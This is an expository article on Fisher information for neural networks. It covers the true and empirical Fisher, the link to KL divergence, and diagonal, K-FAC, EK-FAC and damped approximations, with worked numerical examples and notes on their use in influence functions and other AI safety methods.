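# Fisher Information in AI Safety Methods

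## What Fisher information measures

Fisher information measures how strongly a probability distribution responds to a small change in its parameters. Statisticians first wanted it for estimation, because a sample of data reveals more about a parameter when a slight change in that parameter alters the distribution of the data more. A neural network that assigns probabilities to outputs is also a family of distributions, with its weights as the parameters, so the same quantity applies to it. Researchers compute it for a language model to learn which changes to the weights would alter the model's outputs, and by how much, rather than to estimate the weights, which they already have.

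Ronald Fisher made the quantity central to the theory of estimation in the 1920s, notably in *Theory of statistical estimation* (1925). In 1945, C. R. Rao used it to define a distance between probability distributions. *Cramér-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (Nielsen, 2013) traces the influence of Rao's paper. Shun-ichi Amari applied that geometry to training neural networks in the 1990s, and his *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998) is a standard reference for the resulting method.

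### The score and its second moment

Let p(y | x, θ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to output y on input x. The gradient of the log-likelihood,

s = ∇ log p(y | x, θ),

has one entry for each parameter. Statisticians call it the score. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of that particular output rises as the parameter increases. Probabilities must sum to one, so whatever some outputs gain the others lose, and the score averages to zero over the model's own outputs:

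Σ_y p(y | x, θ) ∇ log p(y | x, θ) = Σ_y ∇ p(y | x, θ) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The mean is therefore useless as a measure of sensitivity, and the second moment takes its place. The Fisher information matrix, "the Fisher" for short, is the average outer product of the score with itself:

F(θ) = E_{x ~ q} E_{y ~ p(· | x, θ)} [ s sᵀ ].

A diagonal entry of F is the mean squared score for one parameter. An off-diagonal entry shows whether increasing either of two parameters tends to raise and lower the probabilities of the same outputs. Since the score has mean zero, F is also the covariance matrix of the score, which is how *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) introduces it.

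In the formula, the inputs x come from a distribution q that the researcher picks, and the outputs y come from the model. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) gives this definition for neural networks, using a set of training inputs in place of q when q's formula is unknown. The definition uses no dataset labels, as *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) states explicitly. Replacing the model's outputs with dataset labels gives a different matrix, called the empirical Fisher. Despite its name, this matrix is not a sampling estimate of F, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) stresses.

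If a coin lands heads with probability θ, then n tosses carry Fisher information n / (θ(1 − θ)), as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives. One toss of a fair coin gives 4. One toss of a coin with θ = 0.99 gives about 101, because a shift of half a percentage point there changes the chance of tails by half. Rao's lower bound states that no unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below the inverse of the Fisher information. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the minimum variance is 0.0025, which is a standard error of five percentage points. Fisher information therefore measures both how precisely data can determine the parameter and how fast the distribution changes with it. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes theק second property, that the distribution changes only slowly nearby where the Fisher information is small.

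F has another form, which the next step needs. Differentiating the log-likelihood twice gives ∇² log p = (∇² p)/p − s sᵀ. Averaged over the model's outputs, the first term becomes the second derivative of a sum that always equals one, so it vanishes. What remains is

F = − E [ ∇² log p(y | x, θ) ],

the average downward curvature of the log-likelihood. Both forms assume that the set of possible outputs does not depend on θ and that the order of differentiation and averaging can be swapped, which holds for the softmax outputs of a language model.

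### KL divergence and distance between models

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ r) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / r(y) ).

The KL divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric. The divergence from a fair coin to one with a 60% chance of heads is 0.0204 nats, and in the other direction it is 0.0201 nats.

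Now change the parameters from θ to θ + δ, where δ is a small update to all the weights at once. The divergence between the old and new models on a given input is the average fall in log-likelihood over outputs from the old model. A Taylor expansion of the log-likelihood gives

log p(y | x, θ + δ) − log p(y | x, θ) = δᵀs + ½ δᵀ(∇² log p)δ + higher-order terms.

Take the average over the old model's outputs. The linear term drops out because the score has mean zero, and the second derivative averages to −F. Reversing the sign and averaging over inputs leaves

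KL = ½ δᵀFδ + terms of third order and higher.

The expansion has no linear term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when δ = 0. The leading term is therefore quadratic, and doubling a small update roughly quadruples the divergence. Martens does the expansion with the two models in the opposite order and gets the same quadratic term, so the asymmetry of KL divergence is negligible for small updates. For large updates, the discarded higher-order terms can outweigh the quadratic one.

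The quantity δᵀFδ also measures how much probabilities change. It equals the average of (δᵀs)², where δᵀs is, to first order, the relative change in the probability of an output. So √(δᵀFδ) is the typical size of that relative change, or more precisely its standard deviation. For example, moving a coin from 50% to 60% heads raises the probability of heads by a fifth and lowers the probability of tails by a fifth, and the Fisher length of the step is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. As Nielsen describes it, Rao constructed this length by using the variance of the relative discrepancy between two neighbouring distributions as the squared length.

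A Riemannian metric is a rule that assigns a squared length to every small step, and the Fisher used this way is called the Fisher metric. The metric varies from place to place, so the distance between two models that are far apart is the sum of small lengths along the shortest path between them. Nielsen notes that this path is hard to find for arbitrary models. Methods for neural networks mostly use the local formula. Strictly, a metric should also give every nonzero step a positive length, but in neural networks some weight changes leave every output the same, and F gives those changes length zero. The matrix then has no inverse, which is one reason methods use damping, adding a small multiple of the identity before inverting.

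The advantage over ordinary distance is invariance to reparameterization. Suppose an engineer replaces a weight w by u = 10w and adjusts the code so that the network computes the same function. A step of 0.1 in w is now a step of 1 in u, and its Euclidean length has grown tenfold although nothing about the model's behaviour has changed. The Fisher entry for u is a hundred times smaller than the entry for w, so the Fisher length is the same in both descriptions. For any smooth, invertible change of parameters φ(θ) with matrix of derivatives J, the general rule is F_θ = JᵀF_φJ. A small step δ in θ becomes Jδ in φ, and

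(Jδ)ᵀF_φ(Jδ) = δᵀF_θδ.

Some other matrices follow the same rule, so this property alone does not single out the Fisher. Nielsen credits Nikolai Chentsov's 1972 monograph with proving that the Fisher is, up to a constant factor, the only invariant metric on families of distributions. Invariance here also requires that all lengths stay the same when the observations are summarized without losing information about the parameters.

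### Pricing an update and choosing one

The quadratic formula estimates the KL divergence caused by a proposed update δ as ½δᵀFδ, in nats. Suppose a model has two parameters and F = diag(100, 1). A step of 0.1 in the first parameter gives an estimate of ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 nats. The same step in the second gives ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005 nats.

The other calculation chooses the update. Let g be the gradient of something the researcher wants to increase, so that a small update δ improves it by about gᵀδ. Without a limit on δ there is no best update, since a longer one always gains more. Set the limit in KL divergence: maximize gᵀδ subject to ½ δᵀFδ ≤ ε. At the best update the gradient of the objective must be proportional to the gradient of the constraint, which means g = λFδ for some positive number λ. Solving for δ and spending the whole budget gives

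δ* = √( 2ε / (gᵀF⁻¹g) ) F⁻¹g.

The direction is F⁻¹g, the natural gradient, and the square root only sets the length. Amari, in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, states that for any metric, the direction of steepest descent is the negative gradient multiplied by the inverse of the metric's matrix. Replacing F with the identity matrix gives ordinary gradient descent, which is the best choice if the Euclidean size of the update is what matters. *GradMetaNet* (2025) describes the direction given by the Fisher as the one that changes the loss most per unit of change in the model's predictions.

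In the two-parameter example, let g = (1, 1), so that equal small changes to either parameter improve the objective equally. The natural gradient is F⁻¹g = (0.01, 1), almost entirely along the second parameter. With a budget of 0.005 nats, the best update is about (0.001, 0.0995), which improves the objective by 0.1005. Within the same budget, an update along the plain gradient can only reach (0.00995, 0.00995), which improves the objective by 0.0199. The change in the first parameter uses nearly all of the budget but contributes only half of this improvement.

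Multiplying a vector by F takes much less computation than multiplying it by F⁻¹. Martens describes how to compute the product with F without forming the matrix, using one linearized forward pass through the network and one backward pass. F has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so a model with a billion weights has a Fisher matrix with 10¹⁸ entries. Methods that need F⁻¹g for a large network, or that store F for later use, therefore have to approximate F.

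### One yes-or-no output

Networks do not usually produce probabilities directly. They produce unrestricted numbers, called logits, which a fixed function turns into probabilities. For one yes-or-no output with logit z, the probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The score with respect to z is 1 − p when the output is "yes" and −p when it is "no". Its second moment is

F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

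This equals the variance of the output, coded as 1 or 0. The two match because this distribution belongs to the exponential family, a broad class in which the Fisher information is always the covariance of the statistic that the parameter multiplies, as *Guiding Time-Varying Generative Models with Natural Gradients on Exponential Family Manifold* (2025) notes.

The Fisher information for the logit, p(1 − p), peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.0099 when p = 0.99. A confident model's logit can therefore undergo a fairly large change with little effect on its output distribution. In the coin example, information grew near certainty because the parameter was the probability itself. The two results agree after a change of units. The probability changes at rate p(1 − p) per unit of logit, and multiplying the coin's information, 1/(p(1 − p)), by the square of that rate gives p(1 − p).

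For a step of finite size, the quadratic formula can give slightly different results in probability and logit. Moving from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.1 in probability or 0.405 in logit. The formula gives ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.0200 nats using probability and ½ × 0.25 × 0.405² = 0.0206 nats using logit, while the true divergence is 0.0204 nats. As Martens shows for natural-gradient updates, invariance is exact for infinitely small steps, or when one set of parameters is a linear function of the other plus a constant. Otherwise it is approximate.

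### The Fisher of a language model

If p is a language model's vector of next-token probabilities at one position, the Fisher information matrix with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which appears in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) as the covariance of the token distribution. Its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, the Fisher with respect to the weights at that position is Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. One can compute the inner matrix exactly by summing over the vocabulary or estimate it by sampling tokens from the model. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) gives recipes for both.

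For whole completions the two distributions need separate statements. Prompts x come from a distribution D, say a set of user questions or a set of harmful requests. Given a prompt, the model samples tokens y₁, y₂, … one after another, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of the completion is a sum over tokens, and so is its score. Products of scores from different positions average to zero, because each token's score has mean zero once the earlier tokens are fixed. This leaves

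F(θ; D) = E_{x ~ D} E_{y ~ p(· | x, θ)} [ Σ_t F_t ],

where F_t is the Fisher of the next-token distribution at position t, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Many implementations run the model over existing text instead and sample only the next token at each position. That is also a true Fisher, but its inputs are passages from the text, and the model might never have written them.

Papers also scale Fisher information differently. The formula above sums over tokens, so a divergence of 0.01 nats per token becomes 5 nats over a 500-token completion. Kunstner and colleagues sum over examples, while Martens averages over them. These scaling factors don't change the direction of F⁻¹g, but they do change the divergence computed for a given parameter change, so a threshold from one paper means little in another until the reader has checked how each paper scales F.

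The Fisher matrix therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the model. For example, a weight that affects only French text might have a Fisher entry of 100 on French prompts and 0 on all others. If 1% of the prompts are French, the entry for the mixture is 1, and changing the weight by 0.1 produces an average KL divergence of 0.005 nats. On the French prompts alone, the same change produces 0.5 nats. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) starts from this dependence. It builds a separate matrix of gradient products for each task, compares the matrices, and treats tasks with little overlap as decoupled.

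AI safety researchers use the Fisher information matrix in four main ways. To trace a behaviour to training data, they apply the inverse of the matrix to a training example's gradient, which estimates how the model would have changed if that example had been weighted differently. To control what a model retains, they use the matrix to measure how much a change to the weights would alter the model's outputs. This measurement is enough for protecting existing knowledge, but removing knowledge also uses the inverse. In reinforcement learning, the inverse gives the direction of a policy update, and the measured change in outputs determines its length. Interpretability researchers mainly use the matrix to measure the effect of changes, often to the model's internal activations instead of its weights.

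## The true Fisher, the empirical Fisher and the Hessian

Papers on neural networks use the name "Fisher" for at least two different matrices, and often use either one in place of a third, the Hessian. All have one row and one column per weight, so code written for one will run on another without an error. They differ in where the labels come from and which derivatives they include.

A training set has N examples, each with an input xₙ and a label yₙ. For a language model, the label is the token that actually comes next in the text. The loss on one example is ℓₙ = −log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ), and training minimizes the average loss. Jₙ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and Aₙ is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓₙ with respect to the logits. As before, s is the score.

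| Matrix | Average over the training inputs of | Outputs used |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher, F | s sᵀ, averaged over the model's outputs | the model's own |
| Empirical Fisher, F̃ | s sᵀ at the label yₙ | the dataset's |
| Gauss-Newton, G | JₙᵀAₙJₙ | none, for softmax outputs |
| Hessian, H | ∇²ℓₙ | the dataset's |

The chain rule connects the last two. Differentiating the loss twice gives

H = G + R, with R = (1/N) Σₙ Σₘ (∂ℓₙ/∂zₘ) ∇²zₘ(xₙ),

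where zₘ is the logit for output m. For a softmax, ∂ℓₙ/∂zₘ is the predicted probability of m, minus one if m is the label. The residual R therefore multiplies each prediction error by the curvature of a logit as a function of the weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves this out because it treats the logits as linear in the weights. The Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which mark directions where the loss curves downward. The other three matrices cannot.

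The true Fisher F and the Gauss-Newton matrix G are equal for softmax outputs trained with cross-entropy. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ for every label, so averaging over labels doesn't change it. Martens proves the same equality for every exponential family whose natural parameters are the network's outputs. The equality requires treating the softmax as part of the loss, because treating it as part of the network gives a different G.

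G and H are equal when R is zero, which happens if the logits are linear in the weights, as in logistic regression, or if every prediction is perfect. R is also zero if the labels at each input occur exactly as often as the model predicts, because the errors then cancel. In that last case F̃ also equals F, and all four matrices are equal. Reinforcement learning can come close to this case. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) shows that if a policy samples its own actions, the matrix computed from the recorded actions equals the true Fisher in expectation. This is no longer guaranteed if the recorded actions come from an older version of the policy.

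The right matrix depends on the question. The KL divergence caused by a small update δ is ½δᵀFδ whatever the labels are, where F is the true Fisher, so the Hessian is the wrong matrix for measuring it wherever the two differ. The effect of retraining on slightly different data depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian describes. The empirical Fisher describes the size of individual gradients and how much they vary between examples.

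### A confident, correct prediction

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of p = 0.99 in a dataset where the answer is always "yes" rather than "no". The Fisher with respect to the logit is p(1 − p) = 0.0099, as before, and the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian are equal to it. The empirical Fisher uses only the dataset's answer, whose score is 0.01, so it is 0.01² = 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller. It therefore underestimates the KL divergence caused by a small step in the logit by a factor of 99. Without damping, multiplying a gradient by the inverse of the empirical Fisher gives an update 99 times too long.

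The score for "no" is −0.99, so that answer contributes 0.01 × 0.99², or about 0.0098, to the Fisher. That is 99% of the total, even though "no" never occurs in the data. The correct label matters most for the loss, but a confident model's Fisher comes mostly from the other outputs. This undercuts the common informal argument that the value at the correct label can replace the average over outputs because that label matters most for the loss. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, makes the replacement for this reason.

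The empirical Fisher can also be too large. If 5% of the labels are "no" while the model still gives "no" a 1% chance, the empirical Fisher is 0.049, about five times the true Fisher. If every label is "no", it is 0.98, or 99 times the true Fisher. A similar error can occur when a researcher computes the empirical Fisher on a dataset of harmful answers for a model trained to refuse harmful requests, because the model gives the opening tokens of those answers a low probability.

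### The argument from a good fit

The usual case for the empirical Fisher is that it approaches the true one when the model fits the data well. Kunstner and colleagues set out what this requires:

1. The examples are independent draws from some true distribution.
2. Some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities of the labels exactly.
3. There is enough data for training to find that setting.
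4. The researcher computes the matrix there, at the minimum of the loss.

Under these conditions the dataset's labels behave like samples from the model, so F̃ approaches F as the dataset grows, and both approach H. The reasoning is valid, but Kunstner and colleagues doubt that the conditions hold in practice.

They tested the second premise with logistic regression on 1,000 points from two Gaussian classes. Logistic regression implicitly assumes that the classes have the same covariance. The empirical Fisher approximated the loss well around the minimum when this was true, but when the covariances differed, it was badly wrong even at the minimum, and more data would not have helped. The problem did not show up in the models' accuracy, which was at least 85% in the cases that broke the assumption and 73% in the case that met it.

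A deep network is flexible enough to satisfy the second premise, but that flexibility may violate the third. A network with many more weights than its data can determine may fit its training labels almost perfectly. Its individual gradients then approach zero, and so does the empirical Fisher. With squared error, the true Fisher does not depend on the errors, so it need not vanish. With a softmax, both matrices shrink, but for a yes-or-no logit the true Fisher shrinks as 1 − p and the empirical Fisher as (1 − p)², so the ratio between them grows without limit.

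Martens gives a one-parameter example of how the Fisher and the empirical Fisher differ away from the minimum. A model predicts a Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1, and the only data point is 0. The loss is θ²/2 plus a constant, the gradient is θ, and the Fisher and the Hessian are both 1. The empirical Fisher is θ². Dividing the gradient by the Fisher gives a step of θ, which reaches the minimum in one update. Dividing by the empirical Fisher gives a step of 1/θ, which gets longer as θ approaches the minimum. From θ = 10 the parameter moves only to 9.9, while from θ = 0.1 it jumps to −9.9.

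Kunstner and colleagues found errors in both the length and the direction of the empirical Fisher's steps on small standard datasets. They tuned the step size and damping separately for each method and ran 100 iterations. The empirical Fisher worked well on one classification dataset, a1a. On another, BreastCancer, its steps had a reasonable direction, but their length led to poor performance. On the Boston regression dataset, its updates sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. These are small linear models, so the results show that the empirical Fisher is not always reliable, but not how large its error is in a language model.

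Another defence of the empirical Fisher is that it is itself a kind of Gauss-Newton matrix, and so approximates the Hessian directly. This is formally true if one treats the probability of the correct label, instead of the logits, as the network's output. But a Gauss-Newton matrix is useful only if the residual, the part of the Hessian it drops, is small. In the example with p = 0.99, the Gauss-Newton part is 0.0001 and the residual is 0.0098. For the usual division, which treats the logits as the output, Kunstner and colleagues bound the residual by the total prediction error times a limit on the curvature of the logits, so it vanishes at a perfect fit. For a softmax, this guarantees only that the residual becomes small in absolute terms, not relative to G, because G also shrinks as predictions become certain.

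Optimizers based on the empirical Fisher still often work well. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that they may succeed by damping updates in directions where the gradient is noisy, which has little to do with curvature.

The empirical Fisher is attractive mainly because training already computes gradients at the dataset's labels. But sampling one label per input from the model takes about as much compute and gives an unbiased, though possibly noisy, estimate of the true Fisher. With 100 examples at p = 0.99 and one sample each, there is a 37% chance of never sampling "no", in which case the estimate is 0.0001, the same as the empirical Fisher. Summing over all outputs avoids this noise. Some implementations take the model's most likely output instead of sampling, which in this example gives 0.0001 every time.

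### Rankings and magnitudes

Many applications need only a ranking, such as which training examples matter most, and a ranking can be correct even when the magnitudes are far off. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) relies on this when it uses gradient products to rank directions in a model's activations. It states that the two matrices agree up to a constant factor in a converged model, and that the ranking is therefore unaffected.

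The factor is not constant. For a correctly labelled yes-or-no example it is p/(1 − p), which is 99 at p = 0.99 and 1.5 at p = 0.6. Suppose one weight changes the logit at a rate of 10, but only on examples with p = 0.99, and another changes it at a rate of 1, but only on examples with p = 0.6. Averaged over the examples each weight affects, their Fisher entries are 0.99 and 0.24, while their empirical Fisher entries are 0.01 and 0.16, so the order reverses. Even a constant factor can change the order of scores computed from the inverse matrix if the damping is a fixed number, because the same damping affects the smaller matrix more.

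One study has checked whether such reversals matter in a real model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences from which small language models learn grammar. They trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked the sentences with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. They computed the scores with an approximation to the inverse of the empirical Fisher. They argue that this choice is acceptable because they use only the ranking of the scores, not their size.

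To test it, they scored a sample of 500,000 sentences with both matrices for one phenomenon, the agreement of words like "this" and "these" with their nouns. The rank correlation was 0.998, and the top 60,000 sentences overlapped by 97%. This is strong evidence for the case they tried, but they tried only one phenomenon, on a previously published model rather than one of the five in the main study. The cut-off was also looser, since 60,000 sentences are 12% of the sample but only 2.5% of the full corpus. A matching cut-off would have compared about the top 12,300.

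The defence fails where the magnitude itself matters, as it does for a limit on KL divergence. It also matters for elastic weight consolidation, a training penalty that holds each weight in place with a strength set by its Fisher entry.

### Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher

The original form of influence functions uses the inverse Hessian, so even the true Fisher is an approximation. *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix* (Lev and Wilson, 2026) analyses how accurate this approximation is. An earlier version of the paper, *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024), bounds the error in predicting how a model changes when one of its n training examples is left out. With the Hessian, the bound shrinks as 1/n², and using the Fisher adds a term proportional to the model's prediction errors divided by n.

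The change in the model also shrinks roughly as 1/n, so more data does not make the added term smaller relative to that change. A better fit does, and at a perfect fit the term is zero. The proof assumes strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This assumption rules out the case where the curvature vanishes along with the errors, and neural networks generally violate it.

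Lev and Wilson's experiments suggest that the Fisher can work as an approximation to the Hessian. Using two convolutional networks, they traced 30 high-loss test images of planes and cars back to training images. They found the same influential images with the Fisher as with the Hessian, and the scores differed by less than 20% of the largest score. On the larger network, the Fisher calculation took 638 seconds on average and the Hessian calculation took 1,501. They also estimated the cross-validation loss of a very wide two-layer network whose Hessian they expected to be nearly singular. The Hessian-based estimates failed, while the Fisher-based ones followed the trend of the test loss.

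Those results concern the true Fisher. Lev and Wilson average over the model's own outputs and note that the empirical Fisher underperforms in several settings.

### What a paper needs to report

Readers cannot tell from a method's name which matrix a paper used. Kunstner and colleagues point out that other programmers have reimplemented elastic weight consolidation and K-FAC, a compact approximation to the Fisher, with the empirical Fisher instead of the true one. The word "empirical" is also ambiguous, because some statisticians apply it to F itself when the inputs are a finite sample, even though the outputs come from the model. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) calls that matrix the "expected empirical" Fisher and the one with dataset labels the "observed empirical" Fisher, which it describes as the most common in practice.

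A paper should therefore state where the labels came from: the dataset, an exact sum over the model's outputs, the model's most likely output, or samples from the model. If it used samples, it should also state how many it drew per input. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) compares several attribution methods and specifies the matrix for each. TrackStar uses observed labels and hence the empirical Fisher, while the paper's K-FAC scores use labels sampled from the model. Without that detail, a reader could think K-FAC's structure caused a difference between the two methods that actually came from the labels.

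The paper should also say whether gradients were squared for each example or after summing over a batch. Optimizers such as Adam keep a running average of squared batch gradients, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reuses such averages as a Fisher estimate. If labels are sampled from the model, squaring the sum still gives an unbiased estimate after rescaling, because the products of different examples' gradients average to zero. With dataset labels, these products need not average to zero, and the estimate is biased when they don't. The same issue arises within a sentence, where code can square each token's gradient or the gradient of the whole sentence.

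The remaining details are the inputs, the scaling, the checkpoint, the layers included and the damping. Dai and colleagues give nearly all of these in one short table, which lists the empirical Fisher, all 2,442,181 training sentences, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the layers they left out, and damping equal to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue.

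## Diagonal, Kronecker-factored and damped approximations

The full Fisher matrix of even one layer of a language model is too large to store. A layer that maps 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill more than a petabyte at four bytes each. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing such a matrix and its inverse exactly takes around Np² + p³ operations for p weights and N examples. For this layer, p³ alone is about 5 × 10²¹.

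Methods that invert the matrix or store it therefore use a smaller substitute.

### The diagonal

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which is the mean squared score of each weight. It takes as much memory as the weights, but dropping the off-diagonal entries loses all information about whether two weights change the same outputs.

Suppose a model's output depends on two parameters, a and b, only through their sum. Their scores are then always equal, so all four entries of F equal f. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 changes no output, so the true value of δᵀFδ is zero, but the diagonal approximation gives 0.02f. Raising both by 0.1 changes the sum by 0.2, so the true value is 0.04f, but the diagonal still gives 0.02f. If the output depends only on the sum of n parameters, changing them all by the same amount gives a true value n times the diagonal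 estimate, so with 1,000 parameters the diagonal underestimates the KL divergence by a factor of 1,000.

Inverting the diagonal makes updates too long for the same reason. If the objective rises at rate g as the sum increases, the natural gradient moves the sum by g/f. The diagonal version moves each of the n parameters by g/f, so the sum moves n times too far and the KL divergence is n² times too large.

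The diagonal approximation is exact when only one weight changes, and right on average when weights move independently at random, because the cross terms then cancel. But gradient descent always gives a and b the same step, and the approximation then underestimates the effect of the change. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, describe the curvature of neural network objectives as highly non-diagonal. They report that an optimizer that uses the off-diagonal entries usually needs about 100 updates where diagonal methods need 10,000 to 100,000, though each of its updates takes much more computation.

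### One block per layer

A block-diagonal approximation keeps all the entries within each layer and sets those between layers to zero. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discarded entries measure how similarly the weights of two layers move the model's outputs. If weights a and b are in different layers, the block-diagonal approximation makes the same errors as the diagonal one.

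Dropping these entries has some theoretical support. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that, in randomly initialized networks with one hidden layer, the entries between blocks shrink relative to those within blocks as the number of output classes grows. Language models have many output classes, but they are deep networks, which the proof does not cover.

Martens and Grosse found that, on a small digit-recognition network, a block-diagonal matrix approximated the inverse of the Fisher reasonably well but the Fisher itself poorly. They explain the difference through linear regression, where an entry of an inverse covariance matrix is large only if one derivative helps to predict another when all the rest are known. Derivatives from the same layer are usually the best predictors, so those from other layers add little. A block-diagonal matrix can therefore be adequate for choosing an update, which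 uses the inverse, but still give a poor estimate of how much the update changes the network's output distribution, which uses the Fisher itself.

### K-FAC

The blocks are still too large, at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries each. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces each block with two small matrices.

A layer multiplies its input activations h by a weight matrix. Let b be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's outputs, before any nonlinearity. The score for the weight from input j to output i is then hⱼbᵢ, and the Fisher entry for two weights is the average of a product of four numbers. K-FAC averages the activations and the gradients separately:

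E[ hⱼhₗ bᵢbₖ ] ≈ E[ hⱼhₗ ] E[ bᵢbₖ ].

In matrix form, the block becomes A ⊗ B, where A = E[hhᵀ] and B = E[bbᵀ]. The Kronecker product, ⊗, replaces each entry of A with that entry times B. For the example layer, A and B together have about 34 million entries. The inverse of the block is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹, so if V is the layer's gradient, arranged like its weight matrix, the approximate natural gradient is B⁻¹VA⁻¹, which requires inverting only two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

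K-FAC ignores any correlation between the products of activations and the products of gradients on the same input. Suppose an input unit's activation h is 1 on French text, which makes up 1% of the data, and 0 elsewhere. If the gradient b is ±1 on French text and 0 elsewhere, the true Fisher entry for the weight is 0.01, but K-FAC gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is 100 times too small. If b is instead 0 on French text and ±1 elsewhere, small changes to the weight have no effect on the output distribution and the true entry is 0, but K-FAC gives 0.0099. Errors like these are most likely for weights that matter only in rare situations, such as those behind a behaviour that only unusual prompts trigger.

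Martens and Grosse derive the exact error. It consists of third- and fourth-order cumulants, which measure dependence beyond pairwise correlation and are zero for jointly Gaussian variables. They call the approximation a major one and doubt that it becomes exact under any realistic assumptions, although it captured the coarse structure of the Fisher on their digit network. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) cites a proof that the approximation is exact for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation functions. With squared-error loss, this is because the gradients b in such a network do not depend on the input and so are independent of the activations.

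The Fisher is harder to approximate for language models because each layer applies the same weights at every token position. The layer's score is therefore a sum of terms, one per position, and these terms can be correlated. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) compares two extremes. If the terms for T tokens are independent, the Fisher block is T times that of one token, and if they are identical, it is T² times as large. For a 512-token passage, the two estimates differ by a factor of 512. No single correction fits every direction in weight space, because terms may be correlated over long distances for weights that respond to a passage's topic but not for weights that respond to grammatical roles.

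### EK-FAC

Along each eigenvector, the inverse of a matrix divides a gradient by the corresponding eigenvalue. K-FAC's eigenvalues are all products of one eigenvalue of A and one of B, so 8,192 numbers determine all 16.8 million. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, introduced EK-FAC, which keeps the eigenvectors uₖ but measures each eigenvalue separately as the mean squared score along its eigenvector:

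Λₖ = E[ (uₖᵀs)² ].

If the French unit's weight were the only one in the layer, this would give the correct value of 0.01. Grosse and colleagues compute Λₖ from gradients summed over all tokens, so it also includes the correlations between positions along each eigenvector.

EK-FAC is a diagonal approximation in rotated coordinates, so it discards the correlations between scores along different eigenvectors. In the two-parameter example, F is diagonal when the coordinates are the sum and the difference of a and b, so nothing is lost. EK-FAC finds these coordinates if, for instance, a and b are the weights from two inputs to the same output and the two inputs are always equal to each other. It cannot find them if a and b are in different layers, because it still treats each layer separately.

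George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC's squared error, summed over all entries of the true block, is never larger than K-FAC's. They also note that a better approximation of the matrix does not guarantee a better natural gradient. Large eigenvalues dominate the squared error, while the inverse depends most on small ones. EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction seems to matter in practice, since Hong and colleagues attribute most of K-FAC's error in influence scores to its eigenvalues.

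EK-FAC stores about 50 million numbers for the example layer, three times the layer's number of weights. For a layer that expands 4,096 inputs to 16,384 outputs, it stores more than five times the number of weights. Grosse and colleagues saved memory on their largest models by splitting each layer into smaller blocks. They also applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the network that process each token separately, and treated the attention weights as fixed. Their scores therefore omit any influence that a training example has through attention weights.

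### Damping

Methods that invert one of these matrices usually add damping, a small multiple λ of the identity. The eigenvectors stay the same, but along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the inverse multiplies the gradient by 1/(μ + λ) instead of 1/μ.

| Eigenvalue | Multiplier without damping | Multiplier with damping of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99 |
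| 0 | no inverse | 100 |

Damping barely changes the multiplier in steep directions but greatly reduces it in flat ones. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for an eigenvalue of 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to 99, close to the 100 that damping alone gives when the eigenvalue is zero. An eigenvalue ten times smaller would give 99.9. In flat directions, the multiplier therefore depends far more on the researcher's choice of λ than on the data.

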